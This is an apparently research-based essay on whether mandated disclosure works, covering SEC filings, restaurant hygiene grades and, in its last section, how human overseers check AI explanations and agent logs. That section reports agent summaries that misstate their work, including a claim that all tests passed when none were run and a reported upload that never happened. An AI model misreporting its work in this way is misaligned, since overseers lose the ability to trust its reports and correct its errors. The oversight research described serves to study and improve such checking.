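Professional analysts mainly read the annual report that American public companies file with the SEC, called a 10-K, and the shorter quarterly report, the 10-Q. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018), in *Lazy Prices*, found that the average 10-K filed between 1995 and 2014 had 44,430 words and the average 10-Q had 15,724, excluding most tables. One annual and three quarterly reports therefore total about 91,600 words, or six hours of reading at 250 words a minute. An analyst who followed 15 companies would need roughly 90 hours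 a year. That is a lot of reading but feasible as part of the job, so lack of time cannot fully explain what professionals miss.

Annual reports grew about sixfold over those two decades, partly because of the same defensive habit that lengthens medical consent forms. Investors can sue a company for leaving out a foreseeable problem, which encourages companies to include even tiny details (Harvard Magazine, 2019).

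Annual reports that are harder to read seem to slow analysts down. Reuven Lehavy, Feng Li and Kenneth Merkley scored more than 33,700 annual filings from 1995 to 2006 on the Fog Index, which rises with longer sentences and more complex words. According to The University Record, a University of Michigan newspaper, analysts took an average of two days longer to revise their forecasts after a less readable report. More analysts also followed the companies with less readable reports, which suggests that investors rely more on intermediaries when a document is difficult.

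Extra analysts do not fully make up for the difficulty of complex reports. Diaz, Njoroge and Shane (2024) found that analysts' forecasts underreacted more to the news after more complex annual reports. Analysts who follow such companies may be more able, but the added uncertainty outweighed their ability. Share prices show a similar delay. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Lee in which prices absorbed less of the earnings news within three days when a quarterly report was longer or less readable.

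None of these studies randomly assigned companies to write clearly or badly, and a complicated business may be hard to forecast even if its reports are clear. Struggling companies also tend to file reports that are harder to read, as Li found in earlier work. The studies therefore show that professionals do worse with complex reports, but not how much better they would do if the same companies wrote simpler ones.

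### The changes that investors missed

Companies often reuse most of last year's text in their reports, so a changed passage may indicate that something has happened. Cohen and colleagues used four measures of similarity to compare every annual and quarterly report with the same company's equivalent report from the year before.

Jaccard similarity divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words in the two combined. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of six words, so their similarity is 5/6, or 0.83. The measure does not capture meaning. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect demand to fall" are opposite forecasts, but their similarity is still 4/6, or 0.67. A low score shows that a company changed much of its wording, which it may have done for reasons other than bad news.

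The changes were usually bad news, and about 86% were negative in tone. Companies that changed their reports more later had lower earnings, more bankruptcies and worse share returns, and their earnings fell short of analysts' forecasts. Buying shares in the companies that changed their reports least, and betting against those that changed them most, would have earned 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month more than standard measures of risk predict, or up to 7% a year. The figure of over 22% a year in the paper's abstract comes only from changes to the section on risks and is statistically less certain.

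On average, prices did not react to the changes in the reports on the filing date, but adjusted over the following months as the news emerged in other ways. This timing is the most important evidence of whether investors understood the reports. It indicates that the changes were not routine and that investors did not grasp their significance when the reports came out.

Baxter International, a maker of medical products, illustrates the pattern. Its annual report of February 2010 mentioned its Colleague infusion pump almost three times as often as the previous year's, and used the word "recall" 50% more often. The company had earlier warned of possible "additional charges" related to the pump, and now warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price did not react. In late April and early May, the *New York Times* reported a regulatory crackdown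 on infusion pumps and then a recall of Baxter's. The shares fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around those articles. Cohen and colleagues chose this case with hindsight, but the averages across all public companies don't depend on it.

To test whether inattention explained the delayed price changes, they obtained the SEC's records of who had downloaded which filings. The delayed changes were smaller when more investors had downloaded both this year's report and last year's, presumably to compare them. This evidence is only suggestive, because those investors might differ in other ways or be drawn to companies already in the news. Investors also responded better when the report included explicit comparisons, with phrases such as "compared to last year".

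The sixfold growth of annual reports may have made the changes harder to spot, but the study does not establish that length was the cause. Simplification also carries a risk, because a two-page summary might well have omitted the warning that Baxter's full report contained. Investors lacked a side-by-side comparison of this year's wording with last year's, which companies already provide for their financial figures.

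Software can now make such comparisons with little effort. In a post on the trading platform QuantConnect, Sun, a member of a student trading group, describes a strategy that ranks the 100 most easily traded American stocks each month, using a ready-made dataset of how similar companies' filings are to their earlier ones. If enough investors use such data, prices should respond sooner, and the profits that Cohen and colleagues found in data ending in 2014 should shrink. However, a similarity score only helps investors find the filings that have changed, and a person or another program still has to work out what the new wording means.

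### How a few careful readers can protect everyone

An ordinary investor can benefit from an annual report without reading it. If enough professionals read it, their trading moves the share price, and everyone else buys at a price that reflects what the report disclosed. This is a version of the informed-minority argument, which Bakos and colleagues tested on software licences. The argument's best-known statement, *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (Schwartz and Wilde, 1979), argues that regulators should ask whether enough consumers compare offers to keep the market competitive, rather than whether the typical consumer is well informed.

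Their example is a market for clothes dryers. Each dryer costs a shop $200 to supply, shops normally charge $400, and no customer will pay more than $500. If a shop sells 100 dryers at $400, it earns $200 on each, or $20,000 in total, which just covers its fixed costs, including a normal return for its owners.

Now suppose the shop raises its price to $500 while its competitors stay at $400. It earns $300 on each dryer but loses every customer who visits another shop. If a third of customers compare prices, it sells about 67 dryers and again earns $20,000, so it gains nothing. If more than a third compare, it loses money. In general, where *X* is the share of customers who compare, *c* the cost of supplying one more item, *p* the competitive price and *m* the most that customers will pay, raising the price to *m* does not pay if:

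*X* ≥ 1 − (*p* − *c*)/(*m* − *c*)

Here that is 1 − 200/300, or one third. The other two thirds can buy from the first shop they visit and still pay a fair price. Schwartz and Wilde cite surveys in which at least 35% of people buying large appliances visited two or more shops, so this market would probably be competitive. They admit that the real inputs, especially the highest price people would pay, are hard to measure.

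The protection depends on several conditions:

- Enough buyers compare offers before they buy.
- Several sellers compete and do not collude.
- Sellers cannot cheaply tell careful buyers from careless ones, so they have to offer everyone the same deal.
- Careful buyers want roughly the same things as everyone else.

The argument has lost support for contract terms, which are harder to compare than prices. Arbel and Shapira (2019) point out in *Consumer Activism* that reading takes time now, while the benefit is uncertain and goes mostly to other people. Each customer does better by leaving the reading to someone else, and if everyone does so, nobody reads. They also argue that companies can increasingly use data to identify demanding customers and satisfy them individually, leaving everyone else with the worse deal. Schwartz himself, in a 2014 article with Ian Ayres on the no-reading problem,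 called for an end to efforts to make every contract term accessible in the expectation that consumers will read the whole document.

Share prices partly support the argument. A company's shares trade at one price at a time, so it is hard to reserve a better deal for careful investors. Prices also reacted sooner when more investors seemed to be comparing reports. But on average the careful minority was too small or too slow to move prices for months. Anyone who noticed the changes could have profited from them, so a private reward for reading doesn't guarantee that enough people will read.

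Arbel and Shapira think that more market discipline comes from "nudniks", a Yiddish word for pests, by which they mean persistent customers who complain, post reviews and sue when a product disappoints them. Sellers may treat everyone better to avoid such trouble, much as restaurants may respond to a public hygiene grade. Customers don't have to read the contract in advance for this to work, but it starts only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed.

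### One seller and one decision-maker

Most of these conditions fail when a single AI developer asks a single overseer to approve a system. The overseer cannot switch to another seller, and if no other developer can supply the system, rejecting it means going without. The overseer is also the only reader, so there is no minority of careful readers to make up for a warning the overseer misses. Nor is there a market price that could reveal the mistake a few months later.

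The developer also knows who the reader is. A dryer shop has to treat every customer as a possible comparison shopper, but a developer can learn what one overseer checks and tends to skip. It could use that knowledge to write a clearer report, or to put unwelcome facts where the overseer is unlikely to look. The last condition is that careful readers want what everyone else wants. An overseer who decides on the public's behalf may share the public's interests, or may care more about getting a useful system quickly.

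Unlike shoppers, an overseer can question the developer, demand further tests, delay the decision or approve the system only on certain terms. One determined reader with a veto could therefore achieve more than a third of the customers in a market could, but the protection then depends entirely on what that reader understands. Adding independent reviewers would reduce this dependence, provided that each reads the difficult parts instead of assuming that another reviewer has.

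## Restaurant hygiene grades and the defence of disclosure

Many cities require restaurants to display a letter grade in the window, usually A, B or C, that summarises their last health inspection. A diner only has to read one letter because a public inspector has already examined the kitchen, whereas a lone overseer has to get through a developer's report without help. Hygiene grades are the best-known claimed success of mandated disclosure. After a 2003 study credited the grades in Los Angeles with cutting hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%, nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the evidence does not support the illness finding, which officials and commentators had cited in 61% of the adoption debates the paper identified.

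### Grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to put inspection results in restaurant windows, and the rule took effect on January 16, 1998. Inspectors start from 100 and deduct points for each violation, such as 5 for food at the wrong temperature or 3 for signs of cockroaches. A restaurant gets an A for 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. A restaurant that scores below 70 gets a card showing its score.

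Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), combined inspection records with quarterly sales tax data for 13,544 restaurants. The staggered introduction of grade cards helped them separate the effect of the cards from other changes. Inspectors visited at random times, so some restaurants received a card months before others. Each of the county's 88 cities could also decide whether to make posting compulsory. The cities that had done so contained fewer than 5% of the restaurants in early 1998 and 80% by the end of the year. In the other cities, restaurants received a card but could choose not to display it.

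Before grade cards were introduced, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no detectable effect on its revenue. Compulsory posting raised revenue by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and lowered it by 1% at those with a C. At a restaurant with average revenue, about $260,000 a year, an A added nearly $15,000. This is good evidence that customers noticed the cards and acted on them, which happened with few of the documents in earlier sections.

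Average inspection scores rose from about 75 to 90 between 1996 and 1998, but much of the increase came from changes in how inspectors counted points. After allowing for those changes, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory posting raised scores by 4.4 points and voluntary posting by 3.3. They warn against concluding that voluntary posting works almost as well, because restaurants may have been preparing for their city to make posting compulsory.

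### Whether an A means a clean kitchen

Some of the rise in scores may have come from lenient grading rather than cleaner kitchens. Before grades were introduced, the distribution of scores was smooth. Afterwards, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short.

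In *Fudging the nudge* (2012), Ho found worse problems in San Diego and New York. As Bubb summarises the results, nearly every San Diego restaurant received an A, and a New York restaurant's score in one year had little correlation with its scores in later inspections. Customers learn almost nothing from a grade that nearly every restaurant gets, or from one that depends mostly on which inspector visited. Ben-Shahar and Schneider had once treated the Los Angeles grades as an effective example of simplification, but in their 2014 book they cited Ho's findings as evidence that accurate and consistent grades are hard to produce.

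### Hospital admissions and a salmonella outbreak

Lenient inspectors might explain the higher scores, so Jin and Leslie examined hospital records, which inspectors cannot influence. In 1998, admissions for digestive illnesses that usually come from food fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. In a fuller analysis that used other digestive disorders as an additional comparison, Jin and Leslie attributed a fall of about 20% to compulsory posting.

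However, Los Angeles County had only 309 to 431 of these admissions a year, few enough for one outbreak to distort the figures. Ho and colleagues gathered hospital records going back to 1983 and reports of salmonella, the most common cause, going back to 1964. The longer record revealed that Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. It peaked around 1994, just before Jin and Leslie's hospital data began. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had the same outbreak but no restaurant grades:

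| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Salmonella cases were already falling before the grades, and in 1998 they fell twice as fast in Orange County as in Los Angeles. The outbreak appears to have come mainly from a single large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with salmonella testing, vaccination and stricter safety procedures, which probably explain much of the decline.

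The original study also had a statistical flaw. To isolate the effect of the grades, a researcher can calculate:

effect = (change in food-borne admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

Food-borne admissions fell by about 17% in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California, while other digestive admissions rose by about 8% in Los Angeles and 9% in the rest of the region, so the estimated effect of the grades is close to zero. But Jin and Leslie's formula used a single trend for both kinds of illness in the comparison region, averaging the 17% fall and the 9% rise into a fall of about 5%. Compared with that average, food-borne admissions in Los Angeles seem to have fallen unusually fast and other digestive admissions seem to have risen unusually fast. Together, these two errors create an apparent effect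 of about 24%.

Ho and colleagues then ran the original formula as if the other Southern California counties had also introduced grades in 1998, though none had. These imaginary grades appeared to reduce food-borne admissions by 24% to 27%, the same range as the estimated effect of the real grades in Los Angeles.

The effect remains in at least one comparison after the formula is corrected. When Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and kept the original list of illnesses, compulsory posting still appeared to reduce admissions by about 18%. When they added campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning, the estimate fell to about 10%, too small to distinguish from chance.

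In their reply to the critique, Jin and Leslie (2019) emphasise that the decline in Los Angeles remains pronounced compared with central and northern California. They accept that it is insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the grades may have had spillover benefits across the region.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, give good reasons to doubt that the grade cards reduced illness. Inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually. Instead, the apparent effect was equally large across Southern California within the first quarter of 1998. In Jin and Leslie's own sample, restaurants had no card to display for about 85% of that quarter. Northern California is also a poor comparison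 because it escaped the outbreak, so illness there had not risen to a peak from which it could fall.

The critics had found the problem while planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and King County. Their trial found no evidence of any health benefit. It had an 85% chance of detecting a 20% fall in illness, but could easily have missed a smaller one.

Both sides now agree that food-borne admissions followed the same path in Los Angeles as in the rest of Southern California, but disagree about why. The outbreak is the better explanation, so there is no good evidence that the Los Angeles grades reduced illness. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and scores, so the evidence that customers responded still stands. The higher scores are harder to interpret, because the fall in illness was the main evidence that kitchens had become cleaner.

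### How a grade differs from a form

A grade still avoids several problems that defeat consent forms and privacy notices. The inspector deals with the details, so the customer isn't overloaded with information. The same scale applies to every restaurant in the county, so people can compare two restaurants without knowing how cold a refrigerator should be. Leslie points out in an article from UCLA that customers see the card before deciding whether to go in, and don't have to work to get the information.

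The restaurant can also respond by improving its hygiene. Before the cards, inspectors could not punish a restaurant for violations if it scored above 60, according to an article by Jin and Leslie in Choices magazine. Only a quarter of restaurants had A-level hygiene. The cards gave the rest a financial reason to improve, and from late 1998 an owner with a bad grade could fix the problems and pay $161 for a new inspection. By contrast, a patient who dislikes a trial's risks can only refuse to join, and one refusal is unlikely to change the trial.

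Presentation matters even for something as simple as a score. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review website Yelp began to show San Francisco's hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants. A special alert on the low-scoring restaurants' pages added little information but was much harder to overlook. It reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert became less likely to receive a second one.

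Grades work best where everyone wants the same thing, and nearly all diners want to avoid food poisoning. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie doubts that a grade for health plans would work as well, because some people want the cheapest plan and others want the best care at any price. Health plans might also change their behaviour to suit the grading criteria, even where the criteria were wrong for them. Fixed criteria can cause disputes over restaurant grades too. Bubb mentions Per Se, one of New York's most expensive restaurants, which lost its A partly for keeping hot food below 140 degrees Fahrenheit. A newspaper columnist objected that such rules are incompatible with first-class cooking.

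Overseers of AI systems are often in the position of the inspector, who has to examine the details before anyone can issue a grade, rather than the diner, who reads the grade. San Diego and New York show that a simple grade is of little use if the inspection behind it is lenient or inconsistent.

### What counts as failure

Craswell objects that nobody can call a disclosure a failure without saying what it was for and how much success they expected. Any disclosure can count as a success or a failure, depending on the standard. If a form improves the decisions of 14% of consumers, for example, whether it was worthwhile depends on what it cost and what the better decisions were worth. Craswell also thinks Ben-Shahar and Schneider chose an unrepresentative sample. They left out voluntary disclosures, and the 2011 version of their article mentioned "some moderate successes", particularly among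 rating systems, but did not discuss them.

How well the Los Angeles grades worked depends on the purpose they are judged against. They had a measurable effect on where people spent their money, which supports their use in helping customers choose among existing restaurants. The evidence that they made restaurants safer is much weaker.

*Disclosure as Distribution* (2021) takes the objection further. Some people support disclosure because they think patients and borrowers have a right to the facts, whether or not they use them. By that standard, a form that nobody understands may still fulfil the discloser's duty. The article also points out that disclosure has not failed if it achieves only some of its aims.

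Ben-Shahar and Schneider's 2014 book, which came out after Craswell's article, does state a standard. They judge disclosure by whether it equips people to understand a choice well enough to make a "well-informed, well-considered decision", and they concede that some disclosures improve understanding without reaching that level. Because the standard comes from the usual justification for disclosure laws, it is a fair test of what lawmakers promise, but it is poorly suited to judging whether a law is worth keeping. A cheap disclosure that helps a minority of borrowers avoid an expensive loan could be worthwhile even if most remain confused. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would answer that the burdens of disclosure are usually larger than they look, since every additional disclosure takes attention away from the others, and that no mandate is justified if its burdens outweigh its benefits.

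### Bad designs or a bad method

Bubb accepts that most long disclosures fail, but he blames particular designs rather than disclosure itself. He compared the reported success in Los Angeles with the failures in San Diego and New York to learn what Los Angeles had done differently, so that other cities could copy it. He was writing in 2015, before the re-analysis, and it now seems most likely that Los Angeles's grades did not reduce illness either. His general argument does not depend on that case, because there are other examples, such as the redesigned American mortgage forms, which clearly raised comprehension in tests.

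Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that supporters of disclosure always propose another redesign. Congress simplified the Truth in Lending Act in 1980 because people found the original disclosures confusing, and reformers made the same complaint after the financial crisis. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that simplification fails because complicated choices are hard to simplify and political pressure soon lengthens any short form. They compare disclosure to bloodletting, which doctors were right to abandon even without a cure to replace it.

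In their more cautious passages, they accept that mandates "may sometimes help" and ask only for a presumption against them. Bubb rejects a presumption in either direction and wants regulators to compare each disclosure with its alternatives, including direct regulation. He expects these comparisons to lead to the repeal of many existing mandates, so the two sides are closer in practice than their rhetoric suggests. They differ most over whether legislatures could be trusted to make such comparisons honestly.

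Bubb also points out that some disclosures change behaviour without informing anyone. When Starbucks had to post calorie counts, the average purchase contained 6% fewer calories, but customers did not know measurably more about how many calories the products had. Seeing the numbers may simply have reminded people to think about their health.

Graphic warnings on cigarette packets raise a harder problem, which is that a change in someone's decision is not enough to show that they have become better informed. About half of smokers die of a smoking-related illness, and by Bubb's calculation, only 41.5% of smokers in one survey underestimated this risk. A frightening picture tends to raise everyone's estimate, so it would make the other 58.5% less accurate. One study estimated that such pictures reduced smoking in Canada by 12% to 20%. Many people would consider this a success, but the pictures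 achieved it by persuading people.

### Successes and gaming

The Regulatory Review's *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015) collected several responses to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book. One of them, *Defending Disclosure*, criticises the book for ignoring cases that seem to work, such as Energy Star labels for efficient appliances, fuel economy ratings for cars and greenhouse gas reporting by companies, but it gives no measurements of their effects. It also mentions passports, driver's licences and tax returns, but these give information to the state and are not meant to help an ordinary person choose, so they don't contradict Ben-Shahar and Schneider's main argument.

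Systematic collections of cases have been more favourable to disclosure. In their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined eight disclosure policies and judged six at least moderately effective. Bubb doubts that three quarters of all such policies work. *Full Disclosure* also treated restaurant grading as a model for other policies based on the Los Angeles evidence alone, so the re-analysis of that evidence weakens one of the book's most important examples.

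In an essay for The Regulatory Review, Ginger Jin, co-author of the Los Angeles study, responds to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument that companies can easily distort simple ratings. She argues that a company would not bother to distort a rating unless it expected the rating to affect its business. She therefore thinks regulators should study the distortions and close the loopholes.

Her argument shows that the rating matters to the company, but customers may still be responding to a misleading number. Ho and colleagues cite a study which found that report cards for heart surgery reduced overall welfare because of how hospitals selected patients. A surgeon can lower a death rate by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients, and the published figure may not show which happened. Gaming can therefore be both a sign that a disclosure is influential and a reason to end it.

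Jin also offers evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure. In theory, customers should assume the worst about a seller who does not disclose, so every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose. In 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to publish their grades. Only 57.6% of inspections led to an online grade. Of the restaurants that did not disclose, 48% had earned an A, so customers who assumed the worst about them would often have been wrong.

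In *Response to Disclosurites*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider urge their critics to work on alternatives that address the underlying problems more directly. They want lawmakers to stop regarding disclosure as a respectable cure for everything. This is a reasonable objection to how legislatures use disclosure, but it is not evidence against any particular case where disclosure has worked.

### Effects that need no ordinary reader

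Jin's strongest examples are disclosures that seem to have changed the discloser's behaviour without much response from the public. After Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, published ratings of kidney dialysis centres, death rates fell at the centres with bad ratings, although the ratings had no effect on overall patient numbers. When water companies had to tell customers about contaminants, large companies reduced their violations by 30% to 44% and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Few of those customers could have switched to another supplier. Before publishing their first reports under a 1986 law, some large companies promised to cut toxic pollution by as much as 90%.

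The evidence from these cases differs in strength. A promise to reduce pollution may not be kept, and some of the dialysis centres may have had an unlucky year before their bad rating and would have improved anyway. The water results are more persuasive because the changes were large and customers had little power to punish a bad supplier. Managers may have feared embarrassment, or may have started to measure a problem they had ignored. Jin notes that a company that has to disclose a problem can no longer claim that it did not know about it.

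A company's disclosure can also provide evidence years later, even if no investor read it at the time. *Defending Disclosure* argues that certified company accounts make fraud less likely, and that when a company lies or hides an important fact, investors and the government can use its statements against it in court. William O. Douglas, a law professor who later joined the US Supreme Court, doubted that ordinary investors would benefit from securities disclosures at all. In a passage Howland quotes in *Are Mandated Environmental, Health and Safety Risk Disclosures Really as Bad*, Douglas wrote that they either lacked the training to use the documents or cared only about a speculative profit.

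Disclosure can also help the discloser legally. Lauren Willis, another contributor to The Regulatory Review's series, argues that the deeper problem is that companies can use it to bind consumers to terms they would not have expected. A long report might likewise help an AI developer argue later that its overseer had known about a risk and accepted it.

Researchers, journalists and campaigners may have the time to read what ordinary people skip. Ho recommends publishing detailed inspection data so that these intermediaries can check how well food safety programmes work and explain the results to consumers. He used inspection records to discover that New York's grades were unreliable, which no customer could have worked out from the letter in a window. A regulator that publishes only the grade would make that kind of checking impossible, so it may be best to publish both a simple summary for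 most people and the full record.

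## Model explanations and agent logs shown to human overseers

People who supervise an AI system often receive an explanation of how it reached an answer or a log of what it did. They read this material to catch the system's errors, which makes their task different from a patient's or a borrower's.

An overseer can err by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. Overall accuracy can obscure which mistake the overseer is making. If an AI is right 90 times out of 100, an overseer who accepts everything is 90% accurate but catches no errors. An explanation therefore has to make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more willing to accept both.

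### A pricing model with its formula visible

In an early test, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*) ran four experiments in which people predicted apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. The model multiplied facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, by fixed dollar amounts and added up the results. Some participants could see these amounts, while others saw only the model's prediction. The model used either two facts or eight, but both versions gave almost identical predictions, so any difference in people's judgement had to come from the presentation.

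The model valued every bathroom at $350,000, so the two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment added $700,000 to its prediction. That was far too much, and an alert participant should have lowered the price.

| Experiment | People | What was new | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected the mistake less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to typical American levels | People corrected the mistake less |
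| 3 | 1,000 | People wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model | No detectable difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | People corrected the mistake less, but only without the warning |

Seeing the formula helped people understand the model. In the first two experiments, those who saw the two-fact version were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But people who could see a formula were worse at correcting the model's large mistake.

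People with a model of any kind predicted the prices of ordinary apartments better than people without one, but they did worse on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. In the first two experiments, the visible eight-fact model produced the worst results on several measures, but the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. They designed the fourth experiment to test whether the numbers kept people from noticing the apartment's odd layout. Some participants saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved their corrections, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

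Distraction describes this result better than overload, because the visible model in the fourth experiment used only two facts. The remedy may be hard to copy, because somebody has to know which feature of a case is unusual before they can point it out, although a separate program might flag some cases automatically. Asking overseers for their own estimate first would be easier. The formula did no measurable harm in the third experiment, where people gave their own estimates first, but that experiment differed from the others in several ways, so the early estimates may not be the reason.

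### Checking the work of a web-browsing agent

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and any of them can go wrong. Many agents therefore come with an action trace, a step-by-step log of what the agent did and the reasons it gave. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how well people find errors in the traces of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

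In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could check its text log, its screenshots and a live view of the browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website, but decided to trust it anyway.

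Participants complained that the log was long and repetitive, but at least one mistake came from a false entry. When the agent ordered a pizza with some extras, the log listed three items added to the cart, although the agent had added only two. The participant read the log and believed it, and shortening the log without correcting that entry would not have prevented the mistake.

The second study tested three kinds of summary, with the full log still available. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a short text cited screenshots, and a checklist listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the checklist. Judging an answer took almost nine minutes with the checklist and six and a half with the other two. Each summary came with different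 tasks, so the checklist's tasks may have been easier. Several participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable, and others because the summary showed supporting evidence.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full log and highlighted the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the existing display and four with the redesigned one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The counts below follow from the paper's percentages and averages.

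| | Existing display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

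People found errors faster with the new display, but they missed just as many. Their accuracy rose slightly, only because they rejected two fewer correct answers. Like patients who read consent forms, they felt better informed than they were, and the new display seems to have made this problem worse, because they became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

The checklist may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers prepared it from the agent's own log, so it showed a green tick beside any requirement the log wrongly recorded as met. However, the size of the rise in confidence is very uncertain because there were only 11 missed errors under each display.

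Another small experiment had similar results. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 web-agent logs and found that only about a quarter of the steps were useful for checking the answer. The paper's program picks out the web pages the agent relied on and reopens them with the same filters and search terms. Fourteen people took an average of 130 seconds to reach a correct answer with the program, compared with 168 seconds with an ordinary display. When the agent was wrong, they found the right answer 68% of the time instead of 61%, a difference of two answers out of 28. Their average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7.

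Faster checking helps an overseer with many logs to review. But both experiments were too small to show whether people caught more errors, and in both, confidence rose much more clearly than accuracy.

### What agents leave out of their own summaries

Software developers often rely on an agent's closing summary and a few spot checks instead of reading the full log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) uses recordings of 5,851 real programming sessions to measure how much of the agent's work these summaries cover.

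A typical session had 59 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and its summary made four claims. On average, a summary mentioned about one action in 11. A language model given only the summary recovered about a fifth of the types of action in the log. Summaries were almost as complete when developers later had to change the agent's code as when they did not, so a sparse summary gives little warning of a problem.

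A summary can reasonably omit some actions, because listing every one would make it as long as the log, and most steps in the web-agent logs had no bearing on the answer. Which actions it omits matters more than whether it omits any. One summary included the claim "All tests pass", but the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. Another described changes as uploaded to a shared copy of the code, although the log contained no upload.

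The study cannot show how common such false claims are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an AI to compare claims with the logs, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. They found the AI far too lenient, so they drew no conclusions from its results.

Agents often state a plan before they act, and on average they abandoned about 28% of the planned steps. The researchers tested whether summaries then resembled the plan more than the work. They reduced the plan *P*, the log *L* and the summary *R* to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated:

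index = LCS(*R*, *P*)/|*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*)/|*R*|

Here LCS is the length of the longest series of actions that appears in the same order in both sequences, and |*R*| is the number of actions in the summary. Suppose an agent plans to read, write and run, but reads, writes and writes again. If its summary describes reading, writing and running, all three actions match the plan and two match the log. The index is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive value means the summary is closer to the plan than to the log.

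The median summary scored zero, but scores rose as agents departed further from their plans. Part of this rise follows from the formula, because the index cannot be positive when every planned step appears in the log in the planned order. In that case, anything in the summary that matches the plan must also match the log. The sessions that departed furthest from their plans provide better evidence, since their typical scores were above zero. Someone who read only those summaries would learn more about what the agent had planned than about what it did.

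An AI reviewer can read the whole trace, but in *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), longer traces hardly changed how well five AI reviewers told sound recommendations from flawed ones. Three of the five became much more inclined to reject, and so rejected more correct work.

### Explanations that argue for an answer

An AI's explanation is usually an argument for its answer, and such arguments tend to increase agreement. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew that they had important information the AI lacked. They still agreed with the AI more often when they saw its reasoning (81.3% for a brief version, 81.7% for an extensive one) than when they did not (77.3%).

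The length of the reasoning made no detectable difference, perhaps because people do not read it closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) had assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, but found that they did not. People may also stop looking for problems once they like the conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who agreed with a model's verdict were less likely to notice flaws in its reasoning.

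*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of explanation with plain evidence. In the experiment, 162 people checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 70% of the answers were right.

| What people could consult | Time per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
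| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three relevant passages | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% |

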